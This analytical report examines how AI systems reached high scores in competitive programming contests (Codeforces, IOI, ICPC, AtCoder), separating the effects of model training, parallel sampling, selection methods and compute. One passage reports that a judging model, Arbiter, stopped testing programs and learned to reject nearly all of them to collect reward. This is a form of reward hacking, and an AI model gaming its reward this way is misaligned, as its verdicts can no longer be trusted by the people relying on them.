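OpenAI tested a series of its models in simulated Codeforces contests, with ten submissions per problem.

| Model | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain of thought | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8th |

The early o3 rated 1,051 points above o1 on Codeforces, and 510 points above o1-ioi when o1-ioi used its full test-time strategy. These gaps reflect both better training and more computation per problem. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at inference by another order of magnitude.

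Comparing reasoning levels within one model is a cleaner test of longer reasoning, because the weights stay the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives Codeforces ratings for two open models at three reasoning levels, with and without a terminal for running code. OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3.

| Reasoning level | 120b, no tools | 120b, terminal | 20b, no tools | 20b, terminal |
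|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1595 | 1653 | 1366 | 1251 |
| Medium | 2205 | 2365 | 1998 | 2064 |
| High | 2463 | 2622 | 2230 | 2516 |

Without tools, going from low to high reasoning effort added 868 points for the larger model and 864 for the smaller one. Each gain is about as large as the 865-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. Most of the gain came between low and medium. OpenAI did not publish how many tokens the models used on Codeforces at each level, so the gain per token can't be calculated from the table.

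Longer reasoning does not help every model this much. Zheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the average number of tokens per problem about fivefold, from about 3,600 to about 19,100, and raised the model's rating by 188 points, from 804 to 992. Perhaps the model had less training in using longer reasoning on problems like these.

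The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the kind of problem. DeepSeek-R1 rated almost 1,400 points higher on combinatorics than DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. On game theory, where a solution often depends on noticing one unexpected pattern, R1 gained little over V3, and Claude did slightly worse with reasoning than without it.

### A slow program to check a fast one

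OpenAI found that o3 often tested its own programs against slow, simple ones when a solution was hard to verify. In an example from the paper, o3 had written a fast solution to a problem about strings and a brute-force one that worked out the full list of possible answers. Its test generated ten random strings of the letters a and b, each between one and four characters long, and compared up to three answers for each string. The two programs agreed every time.

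o1-ioi's test-time strategy compared only finished samples with one another, so it could not repair either program when two of them disagreed. When o3's fast program disagrees with its brute-force one, the fault is probably in the fast one, and the model can fix it before the sample ends. Self-testing thus takes over the job of o1-ioi's generated tests and some of the job of clustering. It doesn't choose between finished samples.

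OpenAI published only this example and gave no figures for how often o3 tested itself or how many more problems it solved as a result. Testing on four-character strings also can't reveal that a program is too slow.

The open models' ratings give a rough idea of how much running code helps. Access to a terminal raised the larger model's rating by about 160 points at both medium and high reasoning, but by only 58 at low reasoning. It lowered the smaller model's rating by 115 points at low reasoning and raised it by 286 at high. A model that stops reasoning early may have little chance to use the terminal's output.

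Zheng and colleagues estimated a larger effect from tools using o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released with o3. At medium effort and without tools, o4-mini's rating was 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 with a terminal and several attempts, and Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap of almost 400 points to tools. But OpenAI ran its test at high effort, which could account for much of the gap. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a single attempt, switching from medium to high effort raised o4-mini's rating from 1793 to 2116.

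### IOI 2024 without subtask prompts

OpenAI tested o3 on the six problems of the 2024 IOI after the contest. For each problem, it drew 1,024 samples from the full problem statement, whereas o1-ioi had worked from a separate version of the statement for each subtask. OpenAI then submitted the 50 samples that had used the most test-time compute, roughly those with the longest reasoning.

o3 scored 395.64 points, 36 above the gold threshold. That was 183 points more than o1-ioi had scored with the same 50 submissions, and 33.5 more than it had scored with 10,000.

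This was a later checkpoint than the one rated 2724, and its training included newer data. OpenAI states that the training data still ended before the 2024 contest, and that a search of the data did not find the contest problems.

It isn't clear why choosing the longest reasoning should work, since a long sample may contain careful checking or may mean the model was stuck. When Samadi and colleagues tried the same kind of rule with gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 problems, it scored 277.36 points, compared with 300.10 for random choice. OpenAI didn't publish o3's score with 50 random submissions or with all 1,024, so outsiders can't calculate o3's selection gap at the IOI or tell whether the rule helped.

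A medal score also doesn't require most samples to be correct, because the IOI keeps the best result on each subtask. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reports that o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached medal level on past IOI problems despite low pass@1 rates.

### Ranking 1,162 samples per problem

OpenAI published much more for Codeforces. The appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* covers 102 problems from 12 contests and compares ten random samples with the ten that a learned scoring function ranked highest. The paper doesn't add up the results, but doing so separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of ranking.

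| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 45.6 (expected) |
| Ten random samples | 61.8 (expected) |
| The top-ranked sample | 62 |
| The ten top-ranked samples | 73 |
| All 1,162 samples | 79 |

The first figure is the total number of correct samples (53,019) divided by 1,162. The second is the chance that ten random samples include a correct one, summed over the 102 problems.

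Submitting ten random samples instead of one solves about 16 more problems, and ranking the samples adds another 11. A single submission chosen by the scoring function does as well as ten random ones. o3 produced at least one correct sample for 79 problems and solved 73 with ranking, so the selection gap is only six problems. No submission strategy could have solved the other 23, because none of o3's samples for them were correct.

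Grouping the problems by their number of correct samples shows where ranking made a difference.

| Correct samples, out of 1,162 | Problems | Ten random samples solve | Ten ranked samples solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 14 | 13 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 25 to 369 | 16 | 11.0 | 16 |
| 483 or more | 50 | 50.0 | 50 |

On about half of the problems, o3 was right so often that selection hardly mattered. On the 16 in the third row, ten random attempts would usually have been enough, and ranking accounted for the remaining successes. Just over half of ranking's contribution came from the 13 problems on which correct programs were very rare.

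On problem 1916E, rated 2300 for difficulty, the scoring function ranked one of the six correct programs first. Ten random picks would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct one. On 2002F1, which had 12 correct programs, o3 failed on its first eight submissions and succeeded on the ninth.

A problem's difficulty for people only roughly predicted its difficulty for o3. On problem 1943B, rated 2000, only one sample was correct, and the ranking did not select it. On problem 1965D, rated 2900, 690 samples were correct.

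Based on the same counts of correct programs, a perfect choice from 100 samples per problem would have solved about 71 problems on average, slightly fewer than the actual ranking solved from 1,162. The larger pool mattered most on the 22 problems rated above 3000. One random sample per problem would have solved 0.3 of them on average and ten random samples would have solved 1.7, while the ten chosen by ranking solved three.

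### How much of the search OpenAI removed

| Part of the system | o1-ioi at the IOI | o3 at the IOI | o3 on Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem | 10,000 or more | 1,024 | 1,162 |
| Separate prompts for subtasks | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Clustering by output | Yes | No | None reported |
| Weights and penalties tuned on past contests | Yes | No | None reported |
| Basis for choosing submissions | Several scores, combined by cluster | Most test-time compute | Learned scoring function |

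OpenAI removed the parts that people had designed specifically for programming contests but kept the large pool of samples and a method of choosing among them.

The paper's introduction claims only that o3 does not depend on "coding-specific test-time strategies defined by humans". The appendix is consistent with that, because a learned scoring function is not a set of rules written by people and its use isn't limited to code. OpenAI had already used one with o1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, where the model solved 74% of the problems with one sample, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when the function ranked 1,000 samples.

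The rating of 2724 came from a trained model combined with heavy parallel sampling. Of the 73 problems the model solved, about 11 depended on ranking a large pool of samples and another 16 on having ten attempts instead of one. The paper therefore goes further than this result supports when it concludes that reinforcement learning "alone" can reach this level of performance.

### What one sample would have scored

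OpenAI did not publish a rating for the early o3 with a single sample per problem, but the totals in the appendix allow a rough estimate. Each problem counts as an opponent with its own difficulty rating, and the estimate is the rating at which a contestant would be expected to solve as many of the 102 problems as o3 did. This gives about 2110 for one random sample, 2530 for ten random samples and 2830 for the ten ranked samples.

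The last figure is about 100 points above OpenAI's own, which also accounts for submission times and places in the standings. The differences between the figures are probably more reliable than the figures themselves. Based on those differences, making ten attempts instead of one adds roughly 400 points, and ranking adds roughly 300. Ten random samples from o3 would probably still have beaten o1-ioi's 2214, even though that rating includes the benefit of its whole selection strategy. Most of o3's lead over o1-ioi therefore seems to come from better samples.

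*OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* (Johnivan, 2025) gives single-attempt (pass@1) ratings of 2517 for the version of o3 that OpenAI released and 2748 for o3-pro. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* specify medium effort for o3 in this comparison and describe o3-pro as the same underlying model, designed to think for longer. The extra thinking thus raised the rating by 231 points, though OpenAI does not specify whether o3-pro does it in one long chain or in several at once.

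With one attempt, o3-pro also scored slightly higher than the early checkpoint had with 1,162 samples and ten submissions. The released model had received further training, and the contests may have been different, so the two ratings don't show how much parallel sampling the longer reasoning replaced.

When a problem counted as solved only if all four attempts were correct, the ratings fell to 2011 for o3 and 2301 for o3-pro.

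The paper also doesn't report how many tokens o3 used, so o3's smaller sample count at the IOI is not evidence that it used less compute. If o1-ioi drew 10,000 samples per problem, o3 drew about a tenth as many. The two models would then have used about the same number of tokens if the extra order of magnitude of reasoning that OpenAI reported for o3 applies to each sample. If o1-ioi instead drew 10,000 samples per subtask, o3 would have used fewer tokens even with that extra reasoning.

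## The 2025 gold medals and what was disclosed about their cost

OpenAI published the number of samples for o3 but not their length, and it published neither for the systems it entered in the biggest contests of 2025. One of those systems scored 533.29 points out of 600 at that year's IOI, well above the gold threshold. About a month later, another solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, where Google DeepMind's entry solved ten. The developers say all three entries followed the human contestants' time limits and submission rules, but those rules did not limit computing power.

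### OpenAI at the 2025 IOI

The 2025 IOI took place in Sucre, Bolivia, with 330 contestants. IOI's *Statistics* give the gold threshold as 438.30 points. OpenAI's system finished 95 points above it, and only five people scored higher. In the breakdown by Samadi and colleagues, the system earned full marks on three of the six problems and lost 35 points on Migrations, almost 25 on Triple Peaks and 7 on World Map. The human winner, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23.

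The Decoder describes the system as an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models, none of which OpenAI had trained for the IOI. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the strongest was the model that had just reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and OpenAI used it without modification. Another model and a basic heuristic chose which of the ensemble's programs to submit. For its 2024 attempt, OpenAI had instead used a specially trained model, generated tests and hand-tuned scoring.

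OpenAI did not disclose how many samples the models generated, how many tokens they used, what hardware they ran on or how much the run cost. There are also no public figures for how many models were in the ensemble, how many submissions the system used, or what it would have scored without the selection step.

### The same rules with different resources

A contest's time limit restricts the length of a single chain of thought, but not how many copies of a model can run in parallel. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per second, one copy can write at most 1.8 million tokens in five hours, and a thousand copies can write 1.8 billion. At that speed, about 2,000 copies could have written all 7.3 billion tokens of Samadi and colleagues' samples during the IOI's ten hours of competition.

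A limit on submissions doesn't make resources equal either. Samadi and colleagues' open model scored just below the silver threshold with 50 samples per subtask and reached a gold-medal score with 5,000, under the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. A ban on internet access keeps a model from looking up solutions but doesn't limit how many copies a developer can run.

OpenAI's score is good evidence that an AI system could solve most of these problems within the contest's time limit, but not that it could do so cheaply.

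The organisers had little control over the AI entries. One company took part onsite and four offsite, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). OpenAI, one of the IOI's new sponsors that year, competed in the online track.

The conditions for AI entrants appear in separate committee minutes from the IOI (2025). Staff could check that the onsite entry had no internet access, but relied on an "honour system" for the online ones. Online entrants could state that they had followed the human time and submission limits, but they also had to state that nobody had supervised or checked their participation for human interaction. The IOI asked every AI entrant for a detailed account of any human involvement, but the conditions did not mention computing power.

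After the contest, the IOI's scientific committee recommended that only onsite AI results be officially accepted in future. Its chair told the delegations that the committee would prefer companies to bring their own hardware, with the IOI monitoring them and enforcing limits. The aim was to prevent cheating, but requiring companies to bring their hardware could also limit their computing power, since the machines would have to fit at the contest site. Without this requirement, an onsite entry could still use a distant data centre. In February 2026, the IOI's governing committee had not yet agreed to hold an AI contest at that year's olympiad, according to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026).

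The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest for school pupils, asks AI entrants to disclose much more. The rules for its 2026 AI track, published by IOAI (2026), also allow 50 submissions per problem and let each developer run its own model, but entrants must declare their tools, any use of multiple agents and any human-written prompts. The organisers also expect them to publish the dollar cost, total tokens and time taken, partly to rank models with equal scores. Only models that the jury can run itself are eligible for awards, so OpenAI's 2025 IOI system could not have won a medal under these rules, because its strongest model was not publicly available.

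### Two entries at the ICPC World Finals

The 2025 ICPC World Finals took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September, with 139 university teams. The best team solved 11 of the 12 problems.

OpenAI took part in an onsite AI track, according to a company post quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. Its system received the same PDF of the problems as the students and had the same five hours, and the contest's judge ran its programs alongside theirs.

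According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, and an experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, all solved by GPT-5. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. Both models could compile and run code but had no internet access.

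Under ICPC rules, the eight rejected programs would have added 160 minutes to the system's total time. They would not have affected its rank, because no human team solved all 12 problems.

Google DeepMind's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, which would have placed it second among the university teams. It solved Problem C, which none of those teams solved, within the first half hour.

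Lin and Cheng also briefly describe how the system used parallel computation. Several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests in a terminal, and then revise the solutions based on all the agents' attempts. The method therefore combines parallel sampling with sequential repair, whereas AlphaCode generated each sample independently of the others.

Google DeepMind did not say how many agents, rounds of revision or tokens its system used. Lin and Cheng mention that paying subscribers could use a "lightweight version" of Deep Think, which suggests that the contest version used more computation. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not check the system that produced them.

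### What a correct first submission shows

OpenAI's ICPC result shows that its system was very good at selection. It solved all 12 problems, so its final selection gap was zero. With one submission per problem, it would have solved 11, for a gap of at most one problem. Twelve problems are a small sample, but a system whose first choice was right two thirds of the time would get 11 or more right only about one time in 20.

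The result doesn't show how many samples the system had to choose from. A model that writes a correct program 95% of the time can submit its first sample. A model that succeeds 1% of the time can draw 1,000 samples, of which about ten will be correct. If its selection method puts one of those ten first 95% of the time, both systems will have the same contest record. The second will have used about a thousand times as much computation if every sample takes the same amount, and more if selection also takes a lot of computation.

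o3's learned scoring function found a correct program on only about half of the Codeforces problems where correct samples were about that rare, even with ten submissions. Picking a correct program on the first try for 11 problems would take a far better selection method. It therefore seems more likely that GPT-5's samples were correct fairly often on most of the 11 problems it solved. OpenAI could confirm this by publishing the share of correct samples for each problem.

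OpenAI did not say why the hardest problem took nine submissions. The system may have had a correct program from the start but ranked eight wrong ones above it, which would be a failure of selection. Or the experimental model may have written the correct program only after the judge rejected earlier ones, in which case the system needed to generate more programs, perhaps guided by the verdicts.

Rohaninejad also said the system used "no bespoke test-time harness". This rules out a harness built for the contest, but a general-purpose system can still draw many samples and have a model choose among them.

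### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its annual finals. In the algorithm division, programs must give exact answers, as at the ICPC. In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the best score they can on an open-ended task, so a system can keep improving the same program until time runs out.

An OpenAI model came second in the 2025 heuristic final after working for ten hours without human help. The winner, a Polish programmer named Przemysław Dębiak and known as Psyho, scored about 9.5% higher, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. OpenAI sponsored the event and did not reveal which model it had used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

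In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak's guess that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's heuristic score. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300.

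OpenAI disclosed a little about the system this time. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at the company, described it as a model with a small harness for scaling up test-time compute. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), he compares the model to GPT-5.6 and says it had no internet access. The report gives no figures for samples, tokens or hardware.

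The system had usually solved all the problems from earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. This time, it still hadn't solved two problems after two hours and several attempts. It solved one after about three hours and the other later, so the longer run helped. But without knowing how many samples the harness ran at once, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much computation those extra hours took.

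Sakana AI, a Japanese company, also credits extra computation for its agent's win against 804 people in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest. The agent used models from several developers and worked for four hours.

### Better models or more parallel samples

In one year, OpenAI's result at the IOI rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th, and its score rose from 59% to 122% of the gold threshold. OpenAI attributes this to better models that need less scaffolding. But the new system may have used many more samples in parallel, and OpenAI has not published the figures that would rule this out.

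The 2024 results are strong evidence that more samples alone were not enough. Even with 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi barely passed the gold threshold, while the 2025 system finished far above that year's threshold with only 50. To get a comparable result from o1-ioi, OpenAI would have needed both more samples and a far better way of choosing among them. A difference in difficulty between the two contests is unlikely to explain so large a change, since the gold threshold also reflects how hard the problems were for people.

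The IMO result also suggests that the models improved. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, in a post quoted by Willison, says that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access, so it could not run a program to check its answers. A model that did well under those conditions, and then at the IOI without further training, probably reasons better than o1 did. OpenAI may still have trained it on many programming problems, even if that training was not specifically for the IOI.

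However, the same post attributes the IMO result to two advances, general-purpose reinforcement learning and "test-time compute scaling". That phrase can mean longer reasoning, more samples or both. The IOI system must have produced more than one candidate solution for at least some problems, because it used a model and a heuristic to choose among them.

OpenAI could have sampled many candidates in 2025 even with a simple selection method. For the 2024 IOI problems, it chose o3's submissions with a single rule but still drew 1,024 samples per problem.

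Brown suggested in 2025 that within a year the model itself might outperform any scaffold his team could devise. The AtCoder system of July 2026 still had a harness for using more computation. Minaiev also said that six months earlier, OpenAI could not have solved most of the contest's problems. OpenAI could have run many samples then too, so his remark suggests that the model had improved, although the harness may also have changed.

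Better models therefore probably explain much of the rise, but those models may also have used more computation than o1-ioi did. A score based on one random sample per problem, along with the length of that sample, would help separate the two effects. OpenAI published enough data about o3 to calculate such a score for Codeforces, but it has published neither the score nor the sample length for its 2025 contest systems.

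## Open-model experiments on the IOI 2025 problems

OpenAI published a score for its 2025 IOI system but no inference budget, so outsiders can't tell how the score would change with more or fewer samples. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, keep them fixed, and test how the score changes with the number of samples, their length or the way of choosing submissions.

In October 2025, Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA became the first to reach a gold-medal score at the IOI with an open model. They drew 195,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the six problems of the 2025 contest, where the gold threshold was 438.30 points out of 600. Newer open models have scored higher with a few thousand samples.

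### How GenCluster chooses 50 programs from thousands

Samadi and colleagues call their method GenCluster. As with o1-ioi, each subtask had its own version of the problem statement. The model wrote up to 5,000 C++ programs for each subtask, and the system discarded any that did not compile.

The system groups the remaining programs by behaviour, much as o1-ioi did, but uses 100 validated inputs per subtask instead of 256. It drops a cluster if its programs give an empty output on any input, for example because they crash.

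A tournament then ranks the clusters, each represented by its program with the longest reasoning. In each game, the model reads the problem and two of these programs, reasons about whether each is correct, and picks a winner. Each cluster plays ten games against randomly chosen opponents and is ranked by its number of wins. Models can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so each program comes first in about half of its games. Playing more than ten games per cluster barely improved the final score.

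Finally, the system works through the subtasks as o1-ioi did, starting with the last, and submits one program from each cluster in order of rank. The model writes every program before the first submission, so the judge's scores affect only which program the system submits next.

### What a hundredfold increase in samples added

GenCluster scored 332.27 points with 50 samples per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000. The higher score would have ranked 26th in the contest, but it is only eight points above the gold threshold and comes from a single run, so a repeat could miss gold. The scores for smaller sample counts are averages of five runs.

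GenCluster finished 87 points behind OpenAI, which scored 533.29. Half of that difference came from one problem, Migrations, on which GenCluster earned 22 points and OpenAI earned 65. GenCluster beat OpenAI by 12 points on Triple Peaks.

The large pool was useful only with a good ranking. Samadi and colleagues took the same 5,000 samples per subtask and tried several ways of choosing up to 50 submissions per problem:

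| How the system chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning in the whole pool | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs won a majority vote | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with clusters ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, with clusters ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

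Random choice scored 300.10, roughly what gpt-oss-120b would get with 50 samples per problem. The average problem had another 32,450 samples, from which choosing the largest clusters gained nothing and the majority vote gained 14 points. GenCluster scored higher than either method even when it used only 50 samples per subtask, a hundredth of the pool.

Submitting the samples with the longest reasoning in the pool scored worse than choosing at random, but using the longest sample to represent each cluster in the tournament scored 40 points more than using a random one. The programs in a cluster already give the same outputs on 100 inputs, so longer reasoning may be a better sign of care within a cluster than in the whole pool.

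### Why the gap to unlimited submissions grows

Samadi and colleagues also scored gpt-oss-120b with every sample submitted, which gives an upper bound on GenCluster's score. At 50 samples per subtask, GenCluster came fairly close to that bound. Both scores rose as the number of samples grew, but the gap between them widened.

For example, suppose one in 1,000 samples solves a subtask, and the system can make eight submissions for it, about an equal share of the 50 allowed on a problem with six or seven subtasks.

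| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance of success with eight random submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.8% |

With 50 samples, even perfect ranking would rarely help, because usually none of the programs is correct. About five are correct in a set of 5,000, so success depends almost entirely on whether the ranking puts one of them near the top.

GenCluster's ranking was good but not perfect. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program in the pool was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters. That figure slightly overstates the ranking's quality, because all the subtasks of a problem share 50 submissions, so a program from a cluster ranked 40th may never be submitted.

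Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on other problems in *Beyond the Verdict*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Arbiter, to judge one program at a time. Arbiter reads the problem and the program, writes and runs its own tests, and gives a verdict without seeing the hidden tests. When the researchers rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it mostly stopped running tests. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could earn a high reward by rejecting everything. They therefore gave most of the reward for a rejection only if Arbiter also produced an input on which the program failed.

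The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved with one submission, chosen from 8 or 64 samples from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The CodeT figures come from an earlier study with different samples from the same model.

| How the system chose | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| CodeT, which uses generated tests and agreement between programs | 72.7% | 70.5% |
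| Arbiter, one review per program | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| Arbiter, eight reviews per program | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| Perfect choice | 81.1% | 86.3% |

Taking eight times as many samples raised the solve rate by five or six percentage points with Arbiter, about as much as with perfect selection. With CodeT, the solve rate fell slightly. But Arbiter needs 64 runs of a second model to review 64 programs once each and choose a single submission, and 512 runs to review each program eight times. GenCluster's selection also adds a lot of computation, since its tournament used as many tokens as all of its sampling.

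### Token limits and the choice of model

Samadi and colleagues also varied the maximum length of a sample. They measured the score with 5,000 samples per subtask and no limit on submissions, so it did not depend on choosing which samples to submit. The scores of gpt-oss-120b, the smaller gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 kept rising up to each model's length limit, which was 120,000 tokens for the gpt-oss models and 64,000 for DeepSeek-R1. The score of Qwen3-235B-A22B stopped rising at about 48,000 tokens, although its limit was also 120,000.

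DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better than the gpt-oss models when all of them had to reason briefly, but worse when they could reason at length.

Raising the token limit doesn't increase token use in proportion, because most samples never reach the limit. The 195,000 samples from gpt-oss-120b used about 7.3 billion tokens, an average of roughly 37,000 each, less than a third of the maximum. A higher limit probably matters most on the hardest subtasks, where the model reasons for longest and a low limit would cut it off before it wrote a program.

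The models also gained different amounts from extra samples. Qwen3 scored higher than gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1 with small pools, but improved more slowly as the pools grew. More samples increase coverage only if the model has a small but non-negligible chance of solving the remaining subtasks, and Qwen3 may have had fewer subtasks of that kind left. gpt-oss-120b led by a wide margin. Even with unlimited submissions, it was the only one of the four that could have reached gold with 5,000 samples per subtask.

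### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale: 492 points from 3,000 samples

Two months after GenCluster, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 492 on the same problems, enough for tenth place. The score came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek trained with looser limits on reasoning length. It had no tools and no IOI-specific training.

DeepSeek drew 500 samples per problem, each up to 128,000 tokens long. It removed programs that failed the public tests, samples that were too long, and samples in which the model wrote that it could not solve the problem. It then submitted the 50 remaining samples with the longest reasoning. The 3,000 samples would have totalled less than 400 million tokens even if every one had reached the maximum length, whereas GenCluster used 14.6 billion, including its tournament.

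This is almost the same selection rule that OpenAI used for o3 on the 2024 problems and that did worst with gpt-oss-120b. One possible reason it did worse there is the size of the pool. DeepSeek submitted at least a tenth of its samples for each problem, while Samadi and colleagues submitted about one in 650. The longest tenth of a pool may be mostly careful work, while the longest 0.15% may be mostly failures to finish. DeepSeek also filtered its samples on the public tests before applying the rule.

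The rule may also have made little difference, and the samples may just have been good. DeepSeek did not publish the score for 50 random submissions or for all 500 samples, so nobody can calculate its selection gap. On the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems, with only 32 samples per problem filtered in the same way, the model solved ten of 12. It solved seven of those on the first submission and needed at most three submissions for any of them.

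However, Speciale's samples are long. On DeepSeek's Codeforces test, it averaged 77,000 tokens and reached a rating of 2701, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 22,000 tokens and reached 2708.

### Training a small model, then using the judge's scores

In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues, from the NVIDIA group that produced GenCluster, published an experiment that separates the effect of training from that of the procedure around the model. They started with Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

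| Stage | Samples per problem | Submissions per problem | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 130 |
| After training on another model's solutions | 1 | 1 | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 291 |
| First round of GenCorrect | 200 | 10 | 360.6 |
| Fifth round of GenCorrect | 1,000 | 50 | 468.2 |

Nearly all of the gain from training came from imitating DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger open model. That model generated 1.2 million solutions with their reasoning, and the small model learned to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning then added only 11 points. The researchers suggest this was because the small model was already strong by then, and because each chain of thought, up to 255,000 tokens long, earned a single reward at its end, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the original model's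 score by about 19 points.

Some of the 161-point gain from training may come from longer samples, which take more compute to generate. Ficek and colleagues do not report the length of the small model's samples before and after training, but its teacher's samples averaged 120,000 tokens on these problems. There is also some risk of leakage, because both the original model and the teacher were released after the contest, although the researchers kept the 2025 IOI problems out of their own training data.

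GenCorrect, the procedure in the last two rows, spends much less effort on choosing submissions than GenCluster. It runs no generated tests and holds no tournament. The model receives the whole problem and decides which subtask to attempt. In each round, the system picks ten programs whose text differs as much as possible, preferring ones that compile and look complete. The aim is for the judge to score ten different ideas.

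From the second round on, the prompt includes earlier programs and their scores, with instructions to choose one subtask that still lacks full marks and write a program for it. The model may borrow from the earlier programs or ignore them. In GenCluster, by contrast, a failed submission has no effect on what the model writes.

Ficek and colleagues also applied GenCorrect to a 550-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 478,000 solutions without further reinforcement learning on programming. With one sample it scored 304 points, 13 more than the small model. After five rounds it led by 34 points, and it passed the gold threshold one round earlier. Its samples averaged about 90,000 tokens. If that average held in every round, the run's 6,000 samples took about 540 million tokens in total.

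Ficek and colleagues reported the result of drawing 200 samples without feedback and keeping the best score on every subtask, as if all 200 could be submitted. They did not test 1,000 samples per problem, submitted ten at a time, with no scores in the prompts, which would have isolated the effect of feedback.

| Model | 200 samples, all submitted | GenCorrect, round 1 (10 submissions) | GenCorrect, round 5 (50 submissions) |
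|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 461 | 360.6 | 468.2 |
| 550 billion parameters | 505 | 343.9 | 502.0 |

In the first round, choosing only ten programs lowered the small model's score by about 100 points and the large model's by about 160. By the fifth round, both models had recovered roughly that loss. GenCorrect used five times as many samples to get about the same score with a quarter of the submissions. This is worthwhile at the IOI, where submissions are limited, but the results don't suggest that feedback took the models far beyond what 200 independent attempts could reach.

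### Other open models with gold-level scores

NVIDIA had also tried judge feedback on earlier models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a silver-level score of 343.37 for a 14-billion-parameter model, with up to 50 rounds of 20 samples. The model's successor, Nemotron-Cascade 2, has 30 billion parameters and generates 40 samples per round. Its prompts include earlier programs with the judge's verdicts, and ideas from successful programs for other subtasks of the same problem.

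Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 439.28, one point above the gold threshold, with up to 2,000 samples. Feedback worked especially well on Triple Peaks, where gradually improving an approximate method raises the score. The model passed 86 points there in five rounds, using at most 200 samples. GenCluster earned 87.66 on the same problem with 5,000 samples per subtask.

NVIDIA also reports a score of 507.66 for Nemotron-Cascade 2 with up to 5,000 samples. At 40 samples per round, that would take 125 rounds, so either the rounds were larger or the run exceeded the stated maximum of 50. NVIDIA says the procedure follows the IOI's rules, but it allows up to 50 rounds per subtask, while the contest allows 50 submissions per problem. The 507.66 is therefore a weaker basis for comparison than the other scores.

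| Model | Samples | How the system chose submissions | Judge's results in later prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Up to 2,000 per subtask | Selection in each round | Yes | 439.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 5,000 per subtask | Clustering and tournament | No | 446.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC with GenCorrect | Up to 1,000 per problem | Ten varied programs per round | Yes | 468.2 |
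| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 500 per problem | Filters, then longest reasoning | No | 492 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC with GenCorrect | Up to 1,000 per problem | Ten varied programs per round | Yes | 502.0 |

The "CC" models are the two that Ficek and colleagues trained. The rows differ in both model and procedure, so the table doesn't show which procedure is best. It does show that a model can reach gold without a large pool of samples. DeepSeek's model scored 45 points more than gpt-oss-120b with a 65th of the samples and a much simpler selection rule.

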